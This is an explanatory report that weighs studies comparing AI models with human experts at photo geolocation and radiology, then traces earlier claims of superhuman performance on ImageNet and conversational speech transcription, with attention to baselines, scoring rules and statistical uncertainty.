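Postma and Ramalho found the models good at reaching the right general area, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot. The GeoGuessr score barely changes at short distances, so they added a logarithmic score that counts every tenfold improvement in distance equally. The exact spot matters more to investigators than to players. A journalist who wants to prove where an attack happened may need to identify the exact building, and can spend days on it. Beating a GeoGuessr champion who has one minute therefore wouldn't show that a model had surpassed investigators.

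In November 2026 the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tested six models and tools on ten photographs from its staff's phones, each from a different country (*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. The Paper compared this with the same 151 km from PIGEON's duels and found that ChatGPT was far ahead of the Champion Division.

That comparison is weaker than Anthropic's. Some of the tools could search the web, and for a photograph from the coast of Chile, ChatGPT cited a government decree that mentioned a pier. The test was also very small, as The Paper acknowledges, and was run only once. With ten photographs, a 95 per cent interval for the median error runs from roughly the second-smallest error to the second-largest. ChatGPT was more than 25 km off on three photographs, so its interval runs from under 1 km to some distance beyond 25 km. Those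 misses also lowered its total score, and GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao both scored higher with less precise guesses.

People and models found different pictures hard. Before the test, the site's fact-checkers had ranked the ten photographs by difficulty. The one they thought easiest, a Los Angeles street with a landmark and a legible bus stop sign, ranked only seventh by the tools' combined score, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools located a picture of middling difficulty, taken in Spain, to within a kilometre. Test organisers who choose pictures that look hard to them may therefore unintentionally favour one side.

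### Why the results differ

| Study | Images | People | Conditions | Main result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | Street View, 458 duels | Players from several divisions | Live and timed; players could move, PIGEON had four views | PIGEON beat Champions, whose median error was 151 km | PIGEON |
| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photographs | None; medians from PIGEON's duels as a proxy | One image, no tools | Best median error 37 km | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and others |
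| Mao and colleagues | Street View, 42 championship rounds | World championship finalists, better of two guesses | Players: one minute and a map. Models: 40 steps, no map | Average score 4,352 for the best model, 4,770 for the finalists | 23 models, including Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
| Talreja and colleagues | 500 Street View scenes | The 2025 champion and two Champion Division players | Experts sometimes had a compass; one prompt for all models | Right country: 91% for the best model, 90–97% for the experts | Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 |
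| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished photographs | Models compared with one another | One set of coordinates per photograph | Best models within 25 km on more than half | Opus, Fable, Gemini 4 Argon and others |
| The Paper | 10 phone photographs | None; the same proxy | One run; some tools could search | Best median error 0.39 km | ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek, Doubao and two geolocation tools |

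Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when we compare similar models. Opus 4.8 trailed the finalists in Mao and colleagues' test, and the newer Opus 5 was slightly behind even the Master Division in Anthropic's. Only the two Mythos models beat the Champions' proxy in Anthropic's test, and Mao and colleagues did not test them. Most of Talreja and colleagues' models date from 2025. So the studies of general models that found people ahead mostly used weaker models, and none of those that found models ahead included human players. PIGEON, a specialised model, is the only model that beat human players on the same locations.

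The choice of score explains some of the remaining disagreement between studies. The studies in which models did better report medians, while those in which people did better report average scores or the share of correct countries. A few wild guesses hardly affect a model's median, but each one lowers its average score and its share of correct countries.

The human opponents also differ. Champion Division players in a duel, two finalists on a stage, and a world champion writing careful notes are all experts, but a model could well beat the first group and lose to the other two.

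Most comparisons between models and people use Street View images. This gives players an advantage, because they have spent years learning what Street View looks like in each country. They may not have that advantage on phone photographs, but none of these studies tested people on the same phone photographs as the models.

### Regional differences

A model's lead may also depend on where the pictures were taken. PIGEON's median error was under 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of its test locations, compared with 44 km overall. Mao and colleagues note that Street View has little or no coverage in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so tests built on it barely measure performance in those places. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) introduced IMAGEO-Bench partly because earlier tests had barely examined geographic bias in language models.

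Such a bias can decide whether a model seems to beat a fixed human figure. Suppose a model gets within 151 km on 70 per cent of photographs from well-documented regions and on 35 per cent of photographs from elsewhere. If three-quarters of the test comes from the well-documented regions, it gets within 151 km on

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 35 ≈ 61 per cent

of the pictures, and its median error is below the Champions'. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is about 44 per cent and its median error is above theirs. Anthropic sampled by continent, which helps, but a continent contains both heavily photographed cities and places that hardly anyone photographs.

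In one of Anthropic's examples, the photograph showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 placed it correctly. A better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

Human experts have regional weaknesses too. GeoGuessr players practise mainly on countries with Street View coverage, so a model might overtake them first in places the game leaves out. An overall score would not show this, so a claim of superhuman geolocation should come with separate results for each region, for both the model and the people.

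### The strongest claim the evidence supports

Together, the studies indicate that a specialised model had passed Champion Division players at timed Street View duels by 2023, and that by late 2026 the best general models could place a typical outdoor photograph within a few tens of kilometres without tools. That is closer than those players usually came in the duels. The general models would probably beat the same players on the same photographs, but this is untested.

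The very best players still seem slightly ahead of the models. The 2025 world champion named more countries correctly than any model in Talreja and colleagues' study, and the finalists' better guesses beat every model in Mao and colleagues'. But the margin over Opus 4.8's best run was small, and stronger models already existed. One of them could plausibly beat a typical finalist now. "Approaching superhuman" is a fair description, although Anthropic's own test couldn't establish it because it included no human scores. The Paper went further, reporting that Anthropic had said models were approaching or even surpassing human level.

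None of the six studies tested GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models they covered were Gemini 4 Argon, which Bellingcat tested, and GPT-6, which The Paper tested. Neither test scored a human on the same photographs.

### A match that would settle it

A test with 20 Champion Division players and 200 Street View scenes would no longer be enough, because the claim now concerns the world championship field and includes ordinary photographs. *Geoguessr-Weltmeisterschaft in Berlin* (Catil, 2026) covers the September 2026 championship, where players had 60 seconds to locate a scene. The organisers of a match could invite all 24 competitors. Suppose 20 accept.

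They would need two separate sets of images, each of which should draw equally on eight regions. One would contain Street View scenes that Google published after the model's training cut-off. The other would contain new phone photographs of public places, with no people in them, taken by photographers who have never posted pictures online. This second set should include places that Street View doesn't cover.

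The model and the players would see the same single image, and neither could search the web. Players would have 60 seconds to click on a map. The model would get an offline copy of that map, so that it doesn't lose points for giving the wrong coordinates for a town it has identified. The organisers would use practice images to settle the model's prompt and number of steps, then allow one answer per image. A missing answer would score zero, but the practice images should make this rare.

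The main score would be the model's average GeoGuessr score minus the average of the 20 players' scores on the same images. Averaging over many players makes the comparison more precise. If every score has a spread of σ from image to image, any two scores on the same image have a correlation of ρ, and K players take part, the spread of the difference is

s = σ × √[1 + 1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K − 2ρ].

With σ = 1,200 points, ρ = 0.5 and K = 20, s is about 870, compared with 1,200 for a single opponent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of L points, the match needs about (2.8 × s / L)² images. Detecting a lead of 125 points, about the gap between the finalists and Opus 4.8 in its best run, would take about 380 images. Four hundred images in each set would be enough, and each player would spend just under seven hours guessing per set, spread over several days.

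The organisers should also name one top player in advance, such as the reigning champion, and compare the model with that player separately. With 400 images and a single opponent, the match could reliably detect a lead of about 170 points. A regional result would rest on 50 images in each set, so it could reliably detect only leads of about 340 points or more.

A separate test should measure how the time limit affects players' scores. On 100 of the images, players would submit a guess after 60 seconds, then have four more minutes to change it. If their scores rose above the model's, the model would be faster than the experts but not better at the task.

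If the model won on phone photographs but lost on Street View, it would probably have the wider knowledge of the world, while the players would still know the game better. If it lost on both, Anthropic's low medians would have come from an easy set of pictures or a weak proxy. If it won on both, and the players didn't catch up even with the extra four minutes, it would be hard to dispute that it had passed the best GeoGuessr players. Comparing the model with investigators would require another match, with web search for both sides, days instead of minutes, and a score that rewards finding the exact spot.

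## Radiology: where models beat radiologists and where they do not

Models do best against radiologists on narrow questions, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. That question has two possible answers, and a specialised model can learn from thousands of examples of each. In the latest comparison, radiologists were still ahead of general models on broad questions such as what is wrong with a patient, which has thousands of possible answers.

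Claims of radiologist-level performance go back to CheXNet in 2017. Its lead over four radiologists in detecting pneumonia was within the radiologists' margin of error. In 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that a Google model outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. A year later, Freeman and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and found that in large studies 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists in consensus.

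### Breast screening with AI: the MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI improves breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Half the women had standard double reading by two radiologists. For the other half, a commercial model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, with the model's output available to them.

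| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82). The radiologists with AI found more cancers without recalling a larger share of healthy women. Their reading workload was also 44 per cent lower in the interim results, according to ecancer's report on the trial.

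Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. Gommers and colleagues had aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they did.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers should have fallen much further if all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Many would probably have been found at that round instead, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one round earlier may still help the woman, but the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent doesn't measure how often it does.

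MASAI does not show that the model is superhuman, because radiologists made the decisions in both groups. A radiologist with a model can beat two radiologists even if the model is a poor reader. Suppose each radiologist finds 65 of every 100 cancers, and two together find only 74 because they tend to miss the same ones. A model finds just 45 of the 100, but it is as likely to find the cancers that the radiologist misses as the ones the radiologist sees. If the radiologist accepts all of its correct marks, the two of them find

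65 + 0.45 × 35 ≈ 81

cancers, about the same share as in MASAI. The figures for single readers are invented, but they show that the trial's result is compatible with a model well below the level of one radiologist. It is also compatible with a model far above that level whose advice radiologists often ignored.

### AI reading mammograms alone

Researchers usually measure how well a model reads alone by running it on old screening examinations and comparing its scores with what happened to the women afterwards. The Danish study of 249,402 screenings found its model roughly level with radiologists. At matched sensitivity, the model's specificity was slightly lower, which amounts to about 500 more healthy women recalled over the whole study.

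*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which a commercial model had an AUC of 0.93 for cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards. This is higher than the average of about 0.89 in the ten-year review of mammography models, but an AUC alone doesn't show how radiologists would have ranked the same women.

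The Norwegian researchers proposed that the model should read first and pass only the high-risk examinations to a radiologist. They estimated that this would cut human reading by about 70 per cent and miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. Removing one of the two radiologists from every examination would cut reading by only half, so a 70 per cent cut means that the model would clear many women whose images no person had looked at. Despite the missed cancers, the programme might find more cancers overall if the model also flagged some that both radiologists had missed and a radiologist acted on those flags.

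Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* describes an analysis of 42,000 examinations from the screening programme in the Utrecht region, where two radiologists traditionally read each one. The researchers concluded that a model could replace the second radiologist, and that the programme would then find more tumours and find them earlier, including ones that later proved clinically significant.

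This is good evidence that the model is at least as useful as a second radiologist, but the first radiologist would still read every examination. The analysis used past examinations, so nobody recalled a woman because of the model's score. When a model flags a cancer that both radiologists missed, counting it as detected in a study of past examinations means assuming that the radiologists would have agreed to recall the woman and that further tests would have found the tumour. They might instead have looked at the marked spot, seen nothing and cleared her.

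These studies and Taib and colleagues' comparison with 1,258 British readers suggest that the best models reading alone are about as good as an average radiologist, and probably better on some sets of cases. None of the studies shows that a model alone beats double reading.

### Prostate MRI in 20 cities

Radiologists reading a prostate MRI also answer a yes-or-no question, but most of the men scanned have already had a suspicious blood test. The question is whether the man has clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer that a pathologist grades as Gleason group 2 or higher. Radiologists score each suspicious area from 1 to 5 on a scale called PI-RADS, and a score of 3 or more normally leads to a biopsy.

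In October 2026 the journal *Radiology* published SCARLET-1, an international study of a successor to the PI-CAI model. The researchers trained the new model on more than 18,000 examinations from 14 countries and tested it on men from three earlier trials, in 20 cities that had supplied none of the training data. The results in the table come from Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist Assessment* (2026) and Yesil's *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026). The share of unverified men comes from the study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025).

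| Group | Men | AUC | Model agrees with the recorded diagnosis | Men without a biopsy result or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (suspected cancer, 11 countries) | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% | about 33% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening, Stockholm) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% | about 67% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening, London area) | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% | about 59% |

The AUC of 0.89 that appeared in the news was therefore the best of three results.

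According to Hall, the model's agreement with the recorded diagnosis was 83.0 per cent in the PRIME group, against 67.4 per cent for radiologists, and 87.7 per cent in IP1-PROSTAGRAM, against 72.8 per cent. Despite this apparently large lead, the researchers were justified in concluding only that the model was comparable to standard radiology readings.

The radiologists' figures are estimates of how often an average radiologist would agree with the diagnosis. Under Saha and colleagues' protocol, they are based on 62 radiologists who read 400 other examinations for PI-CAI, not these scans, and are adjusted for the share of men with cancer. The researchers chose this method because so many men had no biopsy that a direct comparison of accuracy would have been unreliable. For those men, the recorded diagnosis is the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. A model that found a cancer they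 had missed would be scored as disagreeing with the diagnosis, so this measure can't reveal superhuman performance on the scans of these men, who most need checking.

Agreement also depends heavily on the threshold. According to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a review, the PI-CAI radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4 per cent and a specificity of 57.7 per cent. If 30 per cent of the men have significant cancer, radiologists like these would agree with the correct diagnosis in

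0.3 × 89.4 + 0.7 × 57.7 ≈ 67 per cent

of cases, almost exactly the estimate for PRIME. Somebody who cleared every man without looking would score 70 per cent. Radiologists score badly on this measure because they accept many false alarms in order to miss few cancers.

A stricter threshold would remove most of the difference. On a standard bell-shaped model of the scores, a reader with an AUC of 0.86, the average for the PI-CAI radiologists, who cleared 88 per cent of the healthy men would agree with the diagnosis in about 81 per cent of cases, close to the model's 83 per cent. This rough calculation suggests that a 15-point lead in agreement could be mostly due to a difference in caution.

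At a strict threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 73 to 76 per cent and a specificity of 88 to 90 per cent. It compared well with radiologists in the London screening group, where it found a similar number of cancers with over 19 per cent fewer unnecessary biopsies. The comparison was less clear in the Stockholm group, where the model found about 26 per cent more high-grade cancers but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies.

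### Do the differences between hospitals matter?

The headline of ICT&health's *AI spoort prostaatkanker op, prestaties verschillen per ziekenhuis* (2026) says that AI detects prostate cancer and that its performance differs between hospitals. Yesil describes the variation as severe, reporting that the model's AUC was below 0.80 at 7 of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 8.

Small samples could produce much of that spread. The 476 men in PRIME came from 18 cities, about 26 per city. With 8 cancers among 26 men, the measured AUC of a model whose true AUC is 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.09. Chance alone would put the measured AUC below 0.80 at about a quarter of such sites and at 0.90 or more at about a third. If most of the 25 sites were this small, the results are roughly what we would expect from a model that works equally well everywhere.

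The effect of image quality is more convincing. The AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones, whereas age, ethnicity, the cancer's location and the man's baseline risk shifted the average by only 0.02. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the published accuracy. This doesn't show that radiologists would beat the model at hospitals with older scanners, because they probably do worse on poor scans too.

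Accuracy also depends on the reason for the scan. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance for Different Indications?* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of prostate software on 600 men. The software's AUC was 0.813 overall but significantly lower for men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a cancer instead of treating it at once. In these men the software may have to tell a dangerous cancer from a harmless one, which is harder than telling cancer from healthy tissue.

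*Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which letting a model triage the examinations made the diagnostic workflow more efficient without making diagnosis less accurate. The next step is PARADIGM, a prospective trial described in *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), which was due to start recruiting in October 2026 and had interest from 81 centres in 25 countries. Its main outcome is the proportion of men found to have clinically significant cancer, and it will also measure how many are found to have clinically insignificant cancer. A model that found more of both might only have a lower threshold for flagging cancer.

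### RadLE: naming the disease

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a much broader test. The first version, by Datta and colleagues, has 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each reader gives the single most specific diagnosis, without answer options to choose from. An exact match earns one point and a partly correct answer earns half a point. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five models took the test in 2025.

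| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The selection of cases favoured the radiologists. Two radiologists chose the 50 cases from those submitted by colleagues, keeping only those where the image supported one clear diagnosis. Both had also seen every selected condition in the previous five years. The test is fair in that every case has a findable answer, but it leaves out images that radiologists can't diagnose. It can therefore reveal where a model is weaker than radiologists, but is unlikely to reveal where a model detects something they can't.

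In November 2025 the same team tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51 per cent in one run through Google's web interface. Three further runs, with the model set to think for longer, scored 59, 52 and 60 per cent, an average of 57. In one case, an ordinary appendicitis, GPT-5 could not reliably find the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel condition. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described the swelling around it and ruled out the alternatives.

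Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better than GPT-5, but it is less clear that it beat the trainees. Datta and colleagues report that the trainees scored 45 per cent overall, but 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, so either the overall score or the breakdown must be wrong. Weighting the three scores by the number of cases gives 56 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's first run was below that, and its later runs were level with it. With only 50 cases, a model's score is also uncertain by more than ten points either way.

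General models looked much stronger in another test from 2025. Morton, in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day questions*, reports that OpenAI's o1, an older model than GPT-5, answered 56 of 95 quiz questions correctly, while two senior radiologists answered 55 and 63. Questions like these usually come with some text about the patient and a list of possible answers. A model can often answer from the text, as Gu and colleagues found with GPT-5 on journal quizzes. RadLE gave models only the image and an instruction to name the disease.

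### Confidence and handover in RadLE 2.0

The second version of RadLE, published in 2026, compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that readers rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could say "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

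The maximum works out at 10 points a case. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a reader stakes w points on an answer and has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p × w − (1 − p) × w = w × (2p − 1).

At full confidence, an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right scores 4 points on average. One that is 40 per cent likely to be right scores minus 2, so abstaining is better.

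Raw accuracy counts only correct answers. Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 of 200 cases correctly, an accuracy of 60 per cent. One answers every case with full confidence and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. The other says "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong and scores 1,200 − 200 = 1,000, because it is much better at judging which of its answers to trust.

For this reason, the gap between models and radiologists on RadLE 2.0 is much smaller in accuracy than in points. Among the models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, nearly as high as the radiologists', but Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, about 231 points below the radiologists'. A reader could gain about that many points by replacing 23 fully confident mistakes with "I don't know", without making any more correct diagnoses.

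The score can reward readers for overstating their confidence. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every level of confidence, the average gain per point staked is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. A reader who is 60 per cent sure should therefore always claim full confidence, and one who honestly reports moderate confidence scores lower on average. So the score measures whether a reader can tell answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, but it is a poorer measure of calibration. A hospital would also want a stricter cut-off than 50 per cent before acting on a diagnosis of cancer.

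RadLE 2.0 includes a separate index of how well a model hands cases over to a specialist. The index combines how reliable the model's own answers are, what share of cases it handles, and how well it refers uncertain cases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

A model that is less accurate than a radiologist can still be useful if it hands over the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a radiologist alone diagnoses 140 of 200 cases correctly and a model alone diagnoses 130. The model keeps the 120 cases where its confidence scores are highest and gets 108 right. The radiologist reads the other 80 and gets 48 right. Together they diagnose 156 correctly, more than either would alone, and the radiologist reads 80 cases instead of 200. If the model's 120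 cases were chosen at random, it would get only about 78 right and the radiologist would get about 56 right, for a total of about 134.

The leading models in these results came before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the gap in accuracy may have closed since. There is less reason to think the gap in judgement has closed, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were among the models in Gurram and colleagues' tests that kept reporting lesions after editing had removed them.

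### Why models lead on some tasks and trail on others

These studies differ in several ways at once, so the results don't place radiologists and models on a single scale.

| | Breast screening | Prostate MRI | RadLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Recall or clear? | Significant cancer or not? | Which disease? |
| Share of cases with disease | Under 1% | 33% in the PI-CAI reader study | All |
| Choice of cases | Everyone who attends | Men with a raised risk | Hard cases picked by radiologists |
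| Type of model | Specialised | Specialised | Mostly general |
| Best supported result | Model alone is about level with one radiologist | Model is comparable to routine readings | Radiologists ahead, narrowly on accuracy |

The number of possible answers probably matters most. The new prostate model learned a single distinction from more than 18,000 examinations. A general model on RadLE has to find the abnormality, recognise what kind it is and then choose one disease out of thousands, many of which rarely appear in any training data. If it succeeded at each step 80 per cent of the time, it would name the right disease in about half of cases. A model could therefore be quite good at finding abnormalities and still score far below a radiologist.

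The share of patients with disease affects people and models differently. In screening, a radiologist may read hundreds of normal mammograms between two cancers, and can miss a tumour in a moment of inattention. A model doesn't get tired, which may be part of its advantage in screening. On RadLE, every patient has something wrong, so readers know there is something to find.

The choice of cases also affects how well models score. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten older models on 360 published teaching cases and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. On a scale from 0 to 3, o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones. Some Chinese models scored higher on the routine cases, so those cases weren't simply harder. Among the teaching cases, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases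 than on common ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a doctor. The models may have seen some of the teaching cases during training, since that collection is public.

The same benchmark shows how much a radiologist contributes just by selecting images. Adding selected images to the patient's history improved all ten models' scores. But when the researchers supplied the complete scan at its full frame rate, all eight models that could process it scored 5 to 31 per cent lower than they had with the selected images. A CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and somebody has to find the few that matter. In tests that use selected images, such as RadLE, someone has already found them for the model. Newer models may be better at searching whole scans, but their RadLE scores don't measure this.

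Radiologists also normally have more information than the image. The PI-CAI model no longer outperformed radiologists when it was compared with their routine readings, and The ASCO Post reports that the study could not establish that the model was even non-inferior to those readings. The model also received each man's age, prostate volume and blood test result along with the images.

Earlier scans are often part of that extra information, because a small change between scans can be more informative than anything in the latest image. In the Norwegian study, giving the model a woman's earlier examinations did not significantly change its AUC. The earlier images may have added little, or the model may have used them poorly. If radiologists gain more from earlier scans than models do, a reader study that withholds those scans will exaggerate the model's lead. A hospital that wants to know whether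 a model would do better than its own staff should therefore compare the model with the staff's routine reports on the hospital's own patients.

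## Dating when models overtake experts

A comparison between one model and one group of experts shows which was ahead at the time. To find out when models overtook experts, testers have to repeat the comparison with each new model and keep everything else the same. The geolocation and radiology studies can't be compared in this way, because they tested different people on different images and scored the results differently.

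### How to follow successive models

The tester needs a fixed set of images that have never been online, with answers kept private, and should remove any image that appears in a publication. The tester should also use the models under terms that forbid the developer from training on the images, since otherwise the next model could be trained on images from earlier tests.

The experts take the same test as the models, and the tester keeps each expert's score on each image. Anyone can then compare a later model with the median expert or the best one, and calculate how uncertain its lead is.

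Evaluators should run each model on the test several times, because its answers can vary. On RadLE, where the best general model's score rose from 30 to about 57 per cent within 2025, three runs of the same model ranged from 52 to 60 per cent. Repeated runs average out this variation, but they can't correct for a fixed set of images that happens to suit the model or the experts, which affects every comparison made with that set.

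In an invented example, fifteen experts locate 400 unpublished photographs, and the median expert averages 4,300 points. The top expert, whom the tester named in advance, averages 4,480. A panel of three other experts, who discuss each photograph and agree on one guess, averages 4,600. A developer releases a new model every six months. Each measured lead has a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 100 points.

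| Release | Model's average | Lead over median expert | Lead over top expert | Lead over panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4,150 | −150 | −330 | −450 |
| Month 6 | 4,340 | +40 | −140 | −260 |
| Month 12 | 4,430 | +130 | −50 | −170 |
| Month 18 | 4,560 | +260 | +80 | −40 |
| Month 24 | 4,650 | +350 | +170 | +50 |
| Month 30 | 4,720 | +420 | +240 | +120 |

The model's average passes the median expert's in month 6, the top expert's in month 18 and the panel's in month 24. But several of these leads are smaller than their uncertainty, so the tester should report a range from the last release that was clearly behind to the first that was clearly ahead. That gives months 0 to 12 for the median expert, 6 to 24 for the top expert and 12 to 30 for the panel. Four times as many photographs would halve the uncertainty of each lead, but no range could be shorter than the six months between releases.

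Testing many releases also makes it more likely that one will seem better than the top expert by luck. If ten releases were all exactly as good as the top expert, the chance that at least one would seem clearly ahead could be as high as 22 per cent. The tester can guard against this by using a reserve set of images to retest the first release that seems clearly ahead.

### ImageNet in 2015

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and its best-known test is a competition to sort them into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. For the main score, a model names five categories for each image and is wrong only if none matches the label. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for humans. The paper's subtitle described this as surpassing human-level performance.

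Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the human error rate of 5.1 per cent came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0 per cent wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had not thought of the right category as an option.

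The model's lead of 0.16 percentage points equals two or three of the 1,500 images in the first annotator's sample. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about five of those images were mislabelled. From sampling error alone, the 95 per cent interval for the annotator's error rate is roughly 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, so the model tied with one person.

A different baseline would have moved the date by years. The best entry in the 2013 competition, with an error rate of 11.2 per cent, had already done slightly better than the second annotator. On the 204 images that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4 per cent, and the 2015 model had not reached that level. (Like the GeoGuessr finalists' average, this figure takes the better of two answers.)

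*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) measured the human baseline again, much more carefully. Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 images, wrote a guide to easily confused categories, and could look at 100 examples of each category during the test. They gave one answer per image. About a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one valid label, so an answer counted as correct if it matched anything in the image.

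All five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015. They scored between 91.9 and 97.3 per cent on 1,000 of the original images, with a median of 95.7, and the best model available in 2020 scored 95.5. So by 2020 a model had passed the weakest two of the five and was about level with the median. Shankar and colleagues describe the latest models as on par with their best labeller, but in their own statistical test that person was more accurate (p = 0.037). They identified the best labeller from the same scores, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

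The researchers also tested the people and models on 1,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by closely following the original procedure. The people's scores changed by less than one point, but the best model's score fell to 89.6 per cent, below those of all five people. The models' success on the original images had therefore depended partly on details of that set, and anyone who tested only on those images would have concluded too early that the models had overtaken people.

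Kaiming He and colleagues were right about the numbers they compared, and they cautioned that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. But they mistakenly treated one annotator's score as the human level. Shankar and colleagues later reversed the result using better-trained people, but they also changed the scoring, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

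### Conversational speech in 2016 and 2017

The next well-known declaration concerned transcribing telephone calls. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript.

The test, from 2000, has two parts. Switchboard contains conversations between strangers on a set topic, while CallHome contains calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to transcribe.

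*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, October 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8 per cent on Switchboard and 11.0 per cent on CallHome, compared with 5.9 and 11.3 per cent for professional transcribers. To measure the human rate, Microsoft added the recordings to its transcription company's ordinary weekly work without telling anyone that they were a test. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript.

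IBM then paid for more careful human transcription. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used three transcribers with good records, familiarised them with the test's conventions, and had a fourth check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on CallHome. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 per cent, and Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not reached human parity. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that Microsoft's system had reached 5.1 per cent on Switchboard by August 2017, equal to IBM's best transcriber.

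Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, call the human error rate a "moving target". They point out that IBM could have lowered it by hiring more transcribers or letting them confer, and ask how much human effort to allow. On CallHome, IBM's transcribers may also have done better because they heard whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard them in short segments. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the Microsoft system, also found that its original lead over the transcribers was not statistically significant.

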